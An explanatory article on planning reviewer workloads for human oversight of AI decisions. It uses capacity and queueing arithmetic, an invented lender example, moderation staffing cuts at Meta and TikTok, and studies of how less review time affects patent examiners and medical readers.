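# Planning realistic workloads for people who review AI decisions

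## Human review of AI decisions and the arithmetic of reviewer time

Human review of AI decisions means having a person check an AI system's decisions before or after they take effect. Lenders use it for credit decisions, hospitals for scans, social media companies for posts flagged by their software, and software firms for AI-written code. Some of this review is voluntary, but the European Union's AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk systems. Most of these systems can make decisions faster than people can check them, so organizations have to plan how many reviewers to employ, which cases they see and how long they spend on each.

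### What a reviewer does

A reviewer is a person who checks an AI system's output and can approve, change or reject it. In *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025) split the job into monitoring (watching for failures and biased results) and intervention (overwriting a decision, changing the system's inputs or passing the matter to someone else who can act). They adopt four conditions for effective oversight from earlier work by Sterz and colleagues. The overseer must have the means to intervene, know enough to recognise a problem, be in command of themselves (not exhausted or drunk, for instance) and want to do the job properly. The list omits time, but a reviewer with thirty seconds for a loan file can hardly use the knowledge and authority it requires. "Meaningful human review" means review by someone with the time, information, competence and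 authority to reach a different decision.

Organisations usually arrange review in one of three ways, or a mixture of them. Under approval before action, nothing happens until a reviewer agrees, so the lender can't send its letter before then. Under selective checking, reviewers see only a minority of decisions, such as those on large loans or those in which the AI system had low confidence, and the rest go straight out. Routing is the rule that decides which outputs go to a person and in what order. Under audit afterwards, reviewers check a sample of decisions that have already taken effect. An audit comes too late for an applicant whom the lender wrongly refused, unless the lender reopens the case, but it does show how often the system errs. Unlike a backlog of approvals, a backlog of audits doesn't delay anyone's loan.

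Two easily confused figures describe how well review works. The override rate is the share of reviewed AI outputs that the reviewer changes or rejects. The catch rate is the share of the AI's wrong outputs that review finds and corrects. Any case-management system can report the override rate, but the catch rate is harder to get because nobody has a count of the errors that everyone missed. Managers usually measure it by placing seeded test cases, which have known answers, in the review queue. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026), a paper on generative models in software work, recommends seeding faults for this purpose and comparing the override rate with the machine's measured error rate. If a system gets 5% of its cases wrong and reviewers overturn 1% of all cases, they are missing at least four errors in five.

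Automation bias and approval fatigue can lower the catch rate even when a reviewer has plenty of time. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion without looking for evidence against it. Approval fatigue is the decline in scrutiny as a person answers many similar requests for approval. Because of these effects, enough time per case is necessary but not sufficient for good review.

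### The capacity constraint

Handle time is the working time a reviewer spends on one case, from opening it to recording a decision. Multiply it by the number of cases, and the product has to fit inside the time that the team has. Naito (2026), in *Flow-by-Flow*, writes this as

V × L ≤ C

where V is the number of outputs that need review in a period, L is the reviewer time needed to check one of them at the depth the institution requires, and C is the reviewer time available in the same period. Dividing C by L gives the team's review capacity, which is the number of cases it can check in a period at the depth the task requires.

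Naito calls the inequality an uncalibrated hypothesis about institutions, and the paper does not measure where a real patent office or court reaches its limit. The arithmetic is hard to dispute, but L depends on how much depth a task requires. That is a matter of judgement, so a manager who wants the workload to fit the available time can always settle for less depth.

When V × L is larger than C, the team can do only a fraction of the required checking, equal to C / (V × L). Either some outputs go unreviewed or each gets a less thorough check, and Naito points out that both reduce the chance of detecting an error. In workshops run by Faas and colleagues, psychologists and computer scientists had 20 minutes to check an AI system's marking of two exercises with 41 student answers each, which left under 15 seconds per answer. Participants often tried to check every answer anyway, and found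 this ineffective and frustrating. The study was qualitative, with four small groups, so it is better evidence of how people react to more checking than they have time for than of how many errors reviewers miss.

### Available hours and honest handle times

Employers pay for more hours than reviewers can spend on cases. Call-centre planners call the difference shrinkage. *What is Call Centre Shrinkage and How to Calculate It?*, a trade guide from Call Centre Helper, counts holidays, sickness, lateness and paid breaks, as well as time when staff are at work but away from callers because of team meetings, coaching, training, system downtime or helping other departments.

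Courts have published the same calculation for judges. The National Center for State Courts' *Workload Assessment Study for Indiana Trial Court Judicial Officers* (2024) starts with 365 days and subtracts 104 for weekends, 13 for public holidays, 21 for vacation, 4 for sickness and personal leave and 10 for training, leaving 213 working days. It then subtracts 90 minutes from each eight-hour day for administration, committees, travel and other work outside cases, which gives an Indiana judge 83,070 minutes a year for cases. The judges' time records had put the outside work at 78 minutes a day, but a committee of judges raised the figure to 90, partly because their colleagues had probably under-reported it.

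The Indiana study is also a good model for measuring handle time. For four weeks in early 2024, 497 of the state's 507 judicial officers recorded all their working time by type of case, including evenings and weekends. The analysts scaled the minutes up to a full year and divided by the number of cases filed. The average was 41 minutes for a misdemeanour, 19 for a small claim, 1 for an infraction and 4,043 for a death-penalty case. Because the times vary so much, an easily collected sample of small claims alone would have been a poor basis for estimating how many judges Indiana needs.

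If the routing rule sends difficult AI decisions to human reviewers, handle times from a random sample of all decisions will underestimate how long the queued cases take. The sample has to come from the queue and include files with missing documents and applicants whose income makes no sense at first reading.

A time study records how long people take now, which, as the National Center for State Courts notes, does not show how long they should take. No amount of sampling can fix this. Reviewers whose manager has been hurrying them will log short handle times, and a staffing plan based on those times will keep them hurrying. Indiana added a survey and focus groups for this reason, and judges there reported that they often kept up by working outside court hours. Employers of reviewers can also use seeded test cases to measure how the catch rate changes when reviewers get more time.

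### A lender with too few reviewers

The example below uses an invented lender to make the arithmetic easier to follow. All its numbers are also invented, including the error and catch rates.

| Assumption | Value |
|---|---|
| AI loan decisions that need review | 600 a day |
| Wrong decisions among them | 28 a day |
| Handle time for a full check | 8 minutes |
| Length of a shift | 8 hours |
| Time available for cases in a shift | 5.5 hours |
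| Planned utilisation | 80% |
| Catch rate at 8 minutes a case | 80% |
| Catch rate at 3.5 minutes a case | 40% |
| Reviewers at work each day | 8 |

Checking 600 cases a day at 8 minutes each takes 80 hours. Each reviewer has 5.5 hours of the shift for cases, and the lender plans to fill 80% of that time, which gives 4.4 hours, or 33 full checks. Eighty hours divided by 4.4 is 18.2, so the lender needs 19 reviewers present. To have that many on an average working day, it would have to employ about 22 or 23 people, using Indiana's allowances for vacation, sickness and training.

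The lender has 8 reviewers, who together have 35.2 hours for cases, or 44% of what the work requires. They can spend about 3.5 minutes on each of the 600 decisions, or they can spend the full 8 minutes on 264 and leave 336 unchecked. If they do the latter, how the lender picks the 264 matters a great deal. Dropping the 80% target would not provide enough time, since the 8 reviewers have only 44 hours even with every available minute filled.

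At 8 minutes a case, reviewing all 600 decisions would find about 22 of the 28 errors, and at 3.5 minutes it finds about 11. The second figure assumes a 40% catch rate, which is somewhat pessimistic. *Queue & AI* (Bartolucci and Vivo, 2026), a theoretical study of AI output that waits for human checking, uses a curve on which each further minute of review removes the same fraction of the errors that review can still find. On that curve, a team that catches 80% of errors in 8 minutes would catch at least half of them in 3.5. The curve is also an assumption, and a reviewer who needs three minutes just to open the documents and read the application would do worse than it predicts.

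### Why a full schedule fails

Utilisation is the share of a reviewer's available time that cases fill. With 15 reviewers, the lender would have 82.5 available hours for 80 hours of work, so utilisation would be close to 100%. It would pay four fewer salaries than under the plan for 19, but the reviewers could keep up only if cases arrived at an even pace and took 8 minutes each. If no cases arrive between 10:00 and 10:10 and a rush follows at 11:00, a reviewer cannot use the idle ten minutes to work on the later cases, so the backlog remains.

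For the simplest queue, with one reviewer, the average wait before the reviewer opens a case is

average wait = u / (1 − u) × average handle time

where u is utilisation. At 80% the fraction equals 4, so the lender's 8-minute cases would wait 32 minutes on average. At 90% it equals 9, and they would wait 72 minutes. At 95% it equals 19, and they would wait more than two and a half hours. Going from 90% to 95% gets about 6% more cases out of the reviewer and more than doubles the wait.

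These figures apply to a single reviewer who takes cases in order of arrival. Cases arrive at random and independently, at a constant average rate. Handle times follow an exponential distribution, with many short cases and a few long ones. Nobody withdraws an application, and the queue has been running long enough to reach a steady state. A real lender breaks several of these conditions, most obviously by having more than one reviewer. A team of 19 sharing a queue would have much shorter waits than a lone reviewer at the same utilisation, because a case waits only when everyone is busy. Even so, the wait grows without limit as utilisation approaches 100%.

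Bartolucci and Vivo use a more general formula, which multiplies the wait by a factor for the spread of handle times. The factor is (1 + c²)/2, where c² is the variance of the handle time divided by the square of its mean. It is 1 for the exponential distribution and would be one half if every case took exactly 8 minutes. Suppose instead that nine in ten of the lender's cases took 4 minutes and the tenth took 44. The average is still 8 minutes, but the factor rises to about 1.6, and at 80% utilisation the lone reviewer's cases wait 52 minutes instead of 32. A planner who had timed only the 4-minute cases would have made a worse mistake and staffed the whole operation with 10 people. In Bartolucci and Vivo's own application, the long cases are AI errors that slipped past the check and came back as repair work, so an AI tool can shorten the average task and still lengthen the queue.

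Counting the cases in a queue is easier than tracking how long each one waits. Under Little's law, the average number of cases waiting equals the average arrival rate multiplied by the average wait. In *Little's Law*, Little and Graves (2008) present it as a tool for managers. If the lender's 600 cases arrive over an eight-hour day, at 75 an hour, and wait two hours on average, about 150 cases are in the queue at a typical moment.

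Call centres have long faced the same problem. They cannot react immediately to every fluctuation in calls, so they have to schedule overcapacity, according to *A Practice-Oriented Overview of Call Center Workforce Planning*. The lender's 80% target similarly provides a modest amount of spare capacity.

### What a team can do when demand exceeds capacity

Slack in the schedule absorbs ordinary variation in workload, but it isn't enough for a lender with 8 reviewers and work for 19, or for an office whose intake suddenly jumps. Naito cites the Japan Patent Office, which received 82,188 applications in December 2025, about 2.7 times as many as the month before. The trade press linked the surge to AI-assisted drafting. A team with far more work than its reviewers can handle can hire, review fewer cases, let the queue grow, slow the AI system, or shorten each review.

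The lender could hire more reviewers, but it would have to find and train 11 more people, and the solution may not last. Naito proves that if the load on reviewers grows at a compound rate while staff numbers grow linearly, the load eventually exceeds what the staff can handle, whatever the starting margin. If load grows 30% a year and capacity does not otherwise grow, doubling the team delays that point by 2.6 years. The argument concerns fields such as patents and academic publishing, where anyone may submit work, and applies less strongly to a firm that controls its own caseload.

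If the lender reviews fewer cases, 336 decisions a day go out with no human check, and its records show that they were unchecked. *Cost-Sensitive Conformal Prediction and Human-in-the-Loop Abstention for Imbalanced High-Stakes Decision Support* (2026) describes a way to reduce reviews automatically. The AI system passes a case to a person when it cannot narrow the answer down to one. When cases arrive faster than reviewers can finish them, the system tolerates a somewhat higher error rate so that fewer cases count as undecided. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* contains a rule that an action does not belong in an approval queue if the time allowed for the decision is shorter than a competent reviewer needs. Under that rule, the organisation should instead decide openly what limits to put on the AI system when it acts alone.

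The most visible outcome is a growing queue. Eight reviewers who spend the full 8 minutes on each case finish 264 cases a day and fall behind by 336. After a five-day week, 1,680 applications are waiting, which is more than six days' work, and some applicants are calling the lender. Slowing the AI system keeps the queue short, but the lender then processes only 264 applications a day and must turn the rest away or make them wait before processing. Naito's proposal takes this approach. It would cap the load that an institution admits for review and estimate that load from features a clerk or a program can count, such as the claims and pages in a patent application, so that no one has to judge the content first.

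Shortening each review is the only one of the five responses that leaves no visible trace. All 600 decisions still go out the same day, payroll doesn't change, and every file has a reviewer's name on it. The usual reports may even improve. If the lender's reviewers overturn only wrong decisions, cutting reviews from 8 minutes to 3.5 lowers the override rate from 3.7% to 1.9%, and a manager could easily conclude that the AI system has improved. Meanwhile, the number of wrong decisions that pass review rises from about 6 a day to about 17. Institutions correct themselves in response to the errors they observe, as Naito remarks, and they observe fewer when checking is weaker.

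Reviewers may check less even without an order from management. In Bartolucci and Vivo's model, a rational reviewer checks less as the queue lengthens, because every minute spent on one file delays all the files behind it. This result is theoretical and uses no data from real reviewers, but it fits an older hypothesis about services. Oliva and Sterman (2001), in *Cutting Corners and Working Overtime*, hypothesise that firms whose product is intangible and labour-intensive tend to let their standards slip, and that whole industries can get stuck in the habit. The lender would find out that its reviewers were checking less only if it logged handle times and compared them with the 8 minutes in its plan, or seeded the queue with test cases.

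## Why companies shorten review time: the example of content moderation

Companies usually buy AI decision-making systems because they expect to employ fewer people. *'Like drinking from a firehose'* (Tate and Yang, 2026) quotes a senior manager at a large multinational who planned to cut an engineering team to a quarter of its size within 18 months but still had to find out how AI would make that possible. Meta spent the first half of 2026 exploring cuts of up to 60% in many teams, with AI agents taking over the work, but dropped the most ambitious part of the plan when the technology fell short (Reuters investigation, summarised by The Next Web in *Meta planned to cut some teams by 60%*).

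When a company sets its savings target first, every hour of review makes the target harder to meet. Suppose the invented lender replaced 30 loan officers with its AI system. If it then employed the 22 or 23 reviewers it needs for full checks, it would add back about three-quarters as many jobs as it had cut.

Organisations can seldom abolish review altogether because, as Tate and Yang explain, they want a person who answers for the output and can overturn it, for legal and reputational reasons. A reviewer who works very fast can nominally fill that role at a fraction of the price. Stanford Law School's *AI and the Accountability Lag* argues that the marginal cost of an AI decision is very low, while accountability requires someone to look at the particular case, and that organisations respond by keeping up the appearance of responsibility. Many US policymakers assume that accountability survives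 as long as a person reviews the output. Spatola (2026) questions this assumption in *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop*.

### Why reviewer time is easy to cut

Reviewers' pay comes out of a manager's budget every month, while missed errors are rarer, come to light late and often cost someone else money. If a lender wrongly refuses an applicant, that person may borrow elsewhere at a higher rate and never learn of the mistake. A wrongly approved loan does cost the lender money, but perhaps two years later, when the manager who shortened the reviews has moved to another job. Budgets also limited how many suspicious transactions US Bank and TD Bank checked.

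Reviews can get shorter without anyone deciding to shorten them, because AI output grows while the number of reviewers stays the same. Tate and Yang estimate that drafting a document used to take about 80% of the work and reviewing it 20%, and that AI tools have reversed the proportions. Someone who knows little about a subject can now generate a plausible 50-page report in 15 to 30 minutes, which an expert then spends hours correcting. These are rough estimates, but the lender would face the same problem. If applications grew by 10% a quarter, the time its 8 reviewers have for each decision would fall from 3.5 minutes to 2.4 after a year.

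Hurrying reviewers is also enough to raise their approval rate, which a manager may then mistake for proof that review is unnecessary. Reviewers who approved every decision without opening a file would have a 100% approval rate, even if many of those decisions were wrong.

Average handle time has a similar problem when managers turn last quarter's average into next quarter's target. Reviewers who want a good appraisal try to beat the target, so the next average is lower. If they came in 10% under target every quarter, an 8-minute target would fall below 3.5 minutes in two years without anyone having asked how long a loan file takes to check. Staff turnover can also lower the average. Overloaded experts resign, according to Tate and Yang, and the junior colleagues who may replace them are more willing to trust AI-generated work and sign it off quickly.

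### What a missed error costs the lender

Suppose the lender pays each reviewer $40 an hour for an eight-hour shift. Nineteen reviewers cost $6,080 a day and 8 cost $2,560, so employing only 8 saves $3,520 a day. But the smaller team has 3.5 minutes for each case instead of 8 minutes, and lets through 11.2 more errors a day than the larger team.

$3,520 ÷ 11.2 errors ≈ $314 per error

Over 250 working days, shortening review time saves the lender $880,000 and leads to 2,800 more wrong decisions. The lender still saves money overall if these errors cost it less than about $314 each on average, however much they harm applicants.

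The lender's average cost per missed error can stay below $314 even if a few errors are very expensive. If one missed error in a hundred leads to a dispute that costs the lender $25,000, and the rest cost it nothing, the average is $250. If each missed error also costs an applicant $2,000 on average, applicants lose $22,400 a day so that the lender can save $3,520, and the lender's accounts don't include the applicants' losses.

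A lender that considered only its own costs might cut review further. The 8 hurried reviewers catch 11.2 errors a day for $2,560, or about $229 per error. If a missed error costs the lender less than that, it would save money by having no reviewers. A bad loan can easily cost it thousands of dollars, while a wrongful refusal costs it only the profit it would have made on the loan. The cheapest policy would therefore be to check approvals with some care and rush refusals, even though applicants are most likely to want refusals checked.

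### When a cut is justified

Companies are right to drop some reviews. If an applicant's income and credit history are so good that every reviewer would approve the loan, an 8-minute review only makes the applicant wait. Delays can also be harmful, since a buyer can lose a house while a mortgage application sits in a queue, and a violent threat stays online until a moderator gets to it. The work can hurt the reviewer too. Antena 3's *Cea mai periculoasă muncă de pe internet*, citing The Guardian, reports TikTok's claim that its use of AI reduced moderators' exposure to graphic content by 76% in a year.

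The lender could move its $880,000 a year from checking to improving the AI system, with better data and more engineers. The weaker review would catch only 40% of wrong decisions, so the engineers would have to cut those from 28 a day to about 9 to keep the number missed at 5.6, the same as under full review today. That two-thirds reduction would be hard to achieve, but if the engineers managed it, the improvement would last, while the lender would have to pay for full review every year.

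Before shortening its reviews, the lender should use seeded test cases to measure how the extra minutes affect the catch rate. About 50 cases at each speed would be enough to tell a catch rate of 80% from one of 40%. Detecting a fall from 80% to 75% would take about 1,100 cases at each speed, assuming the usual statistical standards (5% significance and 80% power). If the catch rates are nearly equal in a test of the larger size, the lender can reasonably shorten its reviews.

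If the lender wants to stop reviewing some kinds of decision altogether, it should first have experienced staff decide a random sample of those cases afresh, without seeing the AI system's answers. The staff should record wrongful refusals separately from wrongful approvals, and the lender should count what both cost the applicants. A high approval rate can't replace either test.

### Speed targets in content moderation

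Content moderation is the work of checking posts against a platform's rules and removing those that break them. Software does most of it on the largest platforms, and people do much of the rest. Many of these people work for contractors such as the Canadian company Telus, which moderated for Meta in Barcelona from 2018. Meta ended the contract in 2025, putting 2,059 Telus jobs at risk, according to Báo Gia Lai's *Meta cắt giảm hơn 2.000 nhân viên kiểm duyệt nội dung*, a Vietnamese newspaper report that cites Bloomberg and the Spanish union CCOO. Meta said that AI already did about 90% of its moderation work and that ending the contract would not reduce its capacity to moderate.

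A TikTok moderator in London told Wootton-Cane, for *Why UK TikTok employees are considering legal action as whistleblowers speak out*, that the company had at one point expected her to watch 1,200 videos a day. That is 24 seconds per video in an eight-hour shift with no breaks, or 16.5 seconds if she had 5.5 hours for the work, like the lender's reviewers. This is one person's recollection, and many videos are short and harmless, but such a target would leave very little time for those that aren't.

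The London moderators also described software that tracks what TikTok calls a "utilisation rate" and penalises moderators who don't move the mouse or touch the screen within fixed time limits, whatever is on the screen. By their account, the software could count a moderator as idle for watching a long video to the end, although a planner would count that moderator as fully occupied. The statistics feed into grades, which determine bonuses. One moderator said people she knew had stopped taking breaks to get a higher grade.

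Targets of this kind favour speed because it is much cheaper to measure than accuracy. Software can log every mouse movement, but checking whether a moderator made the right decision means paying a second person to watch the video.

### What the published figures measure

The EU's Digital Services Act requires platforms to report indicators of how accurate their automated moderation is and how often it may err. To judge such a figure, a reader has to know what it is a percentage of. Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026), a global publication separate from its reports under the Act, states that the company wrongly removed less than 0.1% of the hundreds of billions of pieces of content that people produced on Facebook and Instagram in a quarter. Most of that content never came up for removal. If there were 200 billion pieces, Meta could have made nearly 200 million wrongful removals. Dividing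 the wrongful removals by all removals would show how often Meta is wrong when it takes something down.

TikTok prefers to publish the share of removals that its software carries out. *TikTok is cutting human moderators in favour of AI* (Elton, 2026) reports that the company removed more than 188 million videos in the second quarter of 2026, over 97% of them with automated detection. TikTok removed the rest, up to 5.6 million videos or about 62,000 a day, in some other way. The percentage doesn't measure how many harmful videos stayed up or how many harmless ones TikTok took down.

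The automated share of removals can also rise when a company dismisses moderators. TikTok reported an automated share of 91% around the time of its London cuts and about 97% for early 2026. If software removes 91 videos and people remove 9, the automated share is 91%. If the company then dismisses so many moderators that people remove only 3, the share rises to about 97%, even though the software works as before and six bad videos remain online. TikTok's software may well have improved in those months, but the higher percentage isn't evidence that it did.

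Meta also has samples of content labelled to estimate prevalence, the share of content on its platforms that breaks a given rule. For nudity and sexual activity on Instagram, the estimate rose from 0.06–0.07% to 0.09–0.11% at the end of 2025. Meta attributes the rise to improvements in reviewers' training and workflows, which changed how the samples were labelled. Meta has started to use AI for this measurement too, and its next reports will include the results. If it doesn't keep enough skilled people to check the samples, it will have no independent way of telling how well its AI moderates.

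### Meta replaces contractors with AI

In May 2025, Meta wrote in its quarterly integrity report that large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots, were beginning to outperform people "for select policy areas", according to an NPR story carried by WYSU (2025). That October, Meta cut jobs in the division that checks its products for privacy and regulatory risks. Thubron's *Meta openly links fresh layoffs to AI-driven automation* reports that an executive told the staff that automated processes needed fewer people than manual reviews and gave more accurate and reliable results.

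In March 2026, Meta said that it would rely less on outside vendors for content moderation over the next few years as more advanced AI systems took over (Meta, 2026). It argued that machines were better suited to repetitive reviews of graphic content and to areas such as drug sales and scams, where offenders keep changing their tactics. The new systems also work in languages spoken by 98% of people online, whereas the older ones covered about 80 languages. In early tests, they found twice as much adult sexual solicitation as the review teams and made over 60% fewer mistakes. They also stopped 5,000 scam attempts a day that no review team had caught. People would still decide on appeals over disabled accounts and on reports to the police.

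According to heise online's *Meta increasingly relies on AI moderation instead of human reviewers*, which summarises a Financial Times report, language models had taken over half of all requests for human review by the middle of 2026, and Meta planned to raise the share to 90% for some types of content by the end of the year. The newspaper's informants said the change would save billions of dollars and help pay for Meta's investments in AI. Meta denied that cost was the reason and pointed to quality, citing tests in which the models made 13% fewer errors than people and found 10% more violations.

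Some employees disagreed. One insider said the models still removed or hid harmless posts and that there was too little oversight for such a fast rollout, according to The Decoder's *Meta employees warn AI moderation rollout is too fast*. Others complained that Meta lacked adequate measures of the models' performance, a claim Meta disputes.

Before an AI system makes real decisions, Meta's staff compare its answers with those of the most experienced reviewers, and Meta deploys it only once it consistently does better than current methods, according to Meta's *Transforming content enforcement with AI* (2026). This rule is sensible, but the current methods may be poor because reviewers have so little time. A model that outperforms people who have 20 seconds per post might do worse than the same people would with two minutes.

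A comparison between AI and people also doesn't settle whether people should check the AI. Suppose the lender's loan officers used to get 32 of 600 decisions wrong. Its AI system gets 28 wrong, about 13% fewer, so the lender has good reason to prefer the system. With a full human check of the system's decisions, errors fall to between five and six. Meta's published comparison doesn't show how well its models would do if careful reviewers checked their decisions. The models also learned from human reviewers' past decisions, so they may have picked up some of the mistakes people made in a hurry.

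The remaining reviewers will probably need more time for each case than before, since Meta intends to leave them the most complex decisions. Suppose half of the lender's 600 cases took 4 minutes each and the other half took 12, for the same average of 8. If the AI system took over all the easy ones, the number of cases would fall by half, but the hours of work would fall by only a quarter, from 80 to 60. The lender would need 14 reviewers at work each day, but a manager who halved the original 19 would have only 10.

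### TikTok's cuts and the objections to them

TikTok has made several rounds of cuts. In August 2025 it announced that it would cut hundreds of jobs in its London trust and safety team, which handles moderation. Reports of the total range from 300 to more than 400. *TikTok y Meta desmantelan sus equipos de moderación en Europa* (Israel, 2026) reports that the company had dismissed 300 people in the Netherlands and 150 in Germany a few weeks before that announcement. *TikTok cuts trust and safety jobs for second straight year* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports a further round in July 2026 that affected Singapore, Malaysia, Indonesia and Europe.

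The largest known European cut of 2026 was in Ireland. Israel puts it at 667 jobs, or 40% of TikTok's staff in the country. Moise (2026), in *Moderarea postărilor pe TikTok se schimbă radical*, reports about 300, citing The Independent, and adds that TikTok planned to create hundreds of specialised posts in Dublin, so the lower number may be a net figure. TikTok described the cuts in London and Ireland as part of a global reorganisation that used new technology and would strengthen safety.

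Moderators doubt that the technology is ready. One told Wootton-Cane that TikTok's AI mistakes finger guns for real guns and stains on a wall for blood, and that it misses comments that use coded emojis to get around the rules. In Dublin, the union Data-CWU objected that TikTok was about to lose the specialists who write the rules and know the local languages, and those who handle the most serious material, such as child abuse and violent extremism.

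Workers also suspect that AI is only part of the explanation. London moderators feared that TikTok would move the remaining human work to lower-paid staff in Morocco, Kenya and Ghana, and The Independent saw internal advertisements for moderators in Morocco. TikTok replied that it has trust and safety roles in various locations. Any savings from such moves would come from lower wages and would not show that the work needs less human time.

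In London the dispute reached an employment tribunal. TikTok announced the redundancies a week before moderators were due to vote on forming a union, and three former employees brought a claim for unfair dismissal and breach of trade union law. TikTok calls the claim baseless. Workload was one reason moderators wanted a union. According to Antena 3, John Chadfield of the Communication Workers Union said they felt they had to do too much with too few resources.

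Politicians and regulators have focused on risks to users. Chi Onwurah, who chairs the UK Parliament's science and technology committee, said in November 2025 that the staff cuts posed a "real risk to the lives of TikTok users". In July 2026 the European Commission accused TikTok of failing to protect minors from cyberbullying and possible predators, which could lead to a large fine. The accusation does not set a minimum number of moderators or a minimum time for reviewing a video.

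## What less time does to reviewers' decisions

Some of the best evidence on shortened reviews comes from patent examination, which involves no AI. Examiners at the US Patent and Trademark Office decide whether an invention is new and inventive enough for a patent. When the office promotes examiners, it expects them to finish each application in fewer hours, so researchers can compare the same examiner's decisions before and after a promotion.

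### Patent examiners with fewer hours

Frakes and Wasserman (2017) made that comparison in *Is the Time Allocated to Review Patent Applications Inducing Examiners to Grant Invalid Patents?* An examiner spent an average of 19 hours on each application. In that time she had to read it, search for earlier inventions (the "prior art"), write up any rejection, answer the applicant's arguments and often interview the applicant's attorney. The law presumes that an application qualifies for a patent, so an examiner who can't find and explain a reason to refuse it has to grant it. The lender's reviewers are in a similar position if they can approve the AI system's decision without comment but must give reasons for changing it.

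The hours depend on the technical field and on the examiner's pay grade, which runs from GS-7 to GS-14 for most examiners. Each promotion cuts the hours by 10–15%. The table gives the hours for a simple field and a complex one, and the change in the grant rate across all fields.

| Pay grade | Hours per application, compound tools | Hours per application, artificial intelligence | Grant rate compared with GS-7 (percentage points) | Same, allowing for years of experience |
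|---|---|---|---|---|
| GS-7 | 19.7 | 45.1 | – | – |
| GS-9 | 17.3 | 39.5 | +3.8 | +2.6 |
| GS-11 | 15.3 | 35.1 | +7.7 | +3.3 |
| GS-12 | 13.8 | 31.6 | +11.5 | +4.9 |
| GS-13 | 12.0 | 27.5 | +14.8 | +6.6 |
| GS-13, may sign some decisions alone | 11.0 | 25.3 | +16.8 | +8.4 |
| GS-14 | 10.2 | 23.4 | +18.6 | +10.3 |

The data cover more than a million applications that about 9,000 examiners decided between 2002 and 2012. Frakes and Wasserman matched the applications with staff lists obtained under freedom of information law. They compared each examiner with herself, so the results aren't affected by some examiners always being more generous than others. Supervisors assign applications more or less at random within a technical group, so a promoted examiner shouldn't receive better inventions than before. As her hours fell by about half, her grant rate rose by 10 to 19 percentage points. The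 average grant rate was 68%.

Examiners also appear to have searched less. In the patents they granted, examiners supplied an average of 55% of the cited prior art, and applicants supplied the rest. The examiners' share was 5 percentage points lower at GS-14 than at GS-7, or 2 points lower after allowing for experience. This is a rough measure because it leaves out every application the examiner refused. Rejections for obviousness, which take especially long because the examiner has to piece together several earlier documents, fell by 5 points as a share of all rejections, from an average of 45%.

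A higher grant rate would be harmless if the additional patents deserved to pass. Frakes and Wasserman tested this by looking at inventions whose owners had also applied to the European and Japanese patent offices, which have similar standards but spend more on each application. Of the US patents in this group, 44% passed at both foreign offices. Patents granted by examiners at GS-14 were 7 percentage points less likely to pass at both than patents granted by examiners at GS-7. The additional patents must therefore have been worse than average, although foreign offices also make mistakes and a below-average patent can still be valid.

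Frakes and Wasserman estimate that the patent office would grant 40,000 to 45,000 fewer patents a year if every examiner had as much time as those at GS-7. By their rough calculation, the savings in litigation would exceed the added payroll. The legal scholar Mark Lemley had argued in 2001 that longer examinations might not be worth their cost, because so few patents end up in court.

### Other explanations for the patent results

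Examiners gain experience as they rise through the grades, but experience alone doesn't explain why they grant more patents after a promotion. Lemley and Sampat (2012), in *Examiner Characteristics and Patent Office Outcomes*, found that more experienced examiners cite less prior art and are more likely to grant patents. But they had no data on promotions, so they couldn't separate the effect of experience from that of having less time. Frakes and Wasserman could, because examiners with the same length of service are often at different grades. They found that the grant rate jumped at each promotion and eventually fell while the examiner stayed at the new grade. After nine years at GS-14, it was over 5 percentage points lower than on arrival. If experience alone made examiners more lenient, the rate would have kept rising. Higher pay is also an unlikely cause, since examiners continue to get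 raises within a grade.

The pattern held in other checks. Among examiners who were promoted from GS-7 to GS-14 during the study, the grant rate rose by about 10 percentage points. The share of applications from large firms, which examiners can't influence, barely changed from GS-11 upwards.

Changes in supervision are a more serious problem for the study. The last two promotions let examiners sign decisions on their own, and they may take less care when nobody checks their work. Grant rates also rose at the earlier promotions, where the formal rules on supervision stay the same, but supervisors may have relaxed informally. Frakes and Wasserman reply that obviousness rejections fell most, as they would if examiners were short of time. This isn't entirely convincing, because examiners who just wanted an easier day would also skip the most laborious work.

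Frakes and Wasserman's later study of drug patents, *Investing in Ex Ante Regulation* (2020), gives a better answer. They used the exact dates of promotions and again took the European office's decisions as a benchmark. They distinguished patents on a drug's active ingredient from "secondary" patents on features such as the dosage or how patients take the drug. Secondary patents are harder to check because the relevant prior art is more scattered and the legal rules are less clear.

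In the year after a promotion, the share of secondary patents that also passed in Europe was 9.7 percentage points lower than in the year before, against an average of 86%. The share had been fairly flat before the promotion. For patents on active ingredients, the drop was 2.3 points, which could be chance. In February 2010 the office gave all examiners two more hours per application, and afterwards more of the secondary patents they granted also passed in Europe. This change involved no promotion, so lighter supervision or relief at being promoted can't easily explain the improvement.

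In the drug study, promotions did less damage when the examiner might have been able to read the European office's search report, which suggests that good information can replace some of the missing hours. The quality of secondary patents also returned to roughly its earlier level within about a year of the promotion. Examiners may have learned to work faster without losing quality, or may have relaxed briefly after being promoted.

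Motivation matters as well as time. *Using Economic Models to Evaluate the Efficacy of U.S. Patent Examination*, a blog post on research with the economist Mark Schankerman, reports that patent screening works relatively well, largely because examiners are well motivated. Even so, examiners might refuse more weak applications if they had more time.

### Faster reading and AI advice

Most reviewers of AI decisions have minutes or seconds for each case. In a 2015 pilot study, Sokolovskaya and colleagues asked five radiologists to read CT scans at their normal speed and at about twice that speed. The rate of major misses rose from 10% to about 27%. The study used only five readers and a few dozen scans, so the size of the increase is very uncertain. Unlike people who review AI decisions, the radiologists also had no AI system suggesting an answer.

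In *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) tested time pressure and AI advice together. They asked 28 pathology professionals, most with over 15 years of experience, to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in 20 tissue images. The participants first worked without AI. At least two weeks later, they saw the same images with an AI system's estimates, which were very accurate for about half the images and often badly wrong for the rest. In both rounds, half the images came with a 10-second countdown.

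The AI system's estimates helped on average. Participants' mean error fell from 13.6 to 11.7 percentage points without the countdown, and from 15.3 to 12.2 with the countdown. Some of this improvement may be due to practice, because everyone did the AI round second.

The results look worse at the threshold that matters for treatment. One kind of DNA test needs a sample with at least 25% tumour cells, so a pathologist's estimate has to fall on the right side of that line. Participants followed the AI system from the right side to the wrong one in 38 of the 560 assessments with AI, and from the wrong side to the right one in only 29. The 38 cases are 7% of all assessments with AI, including those in which the system was right, so it misled people in a larger share of the cases in which it was wrong.

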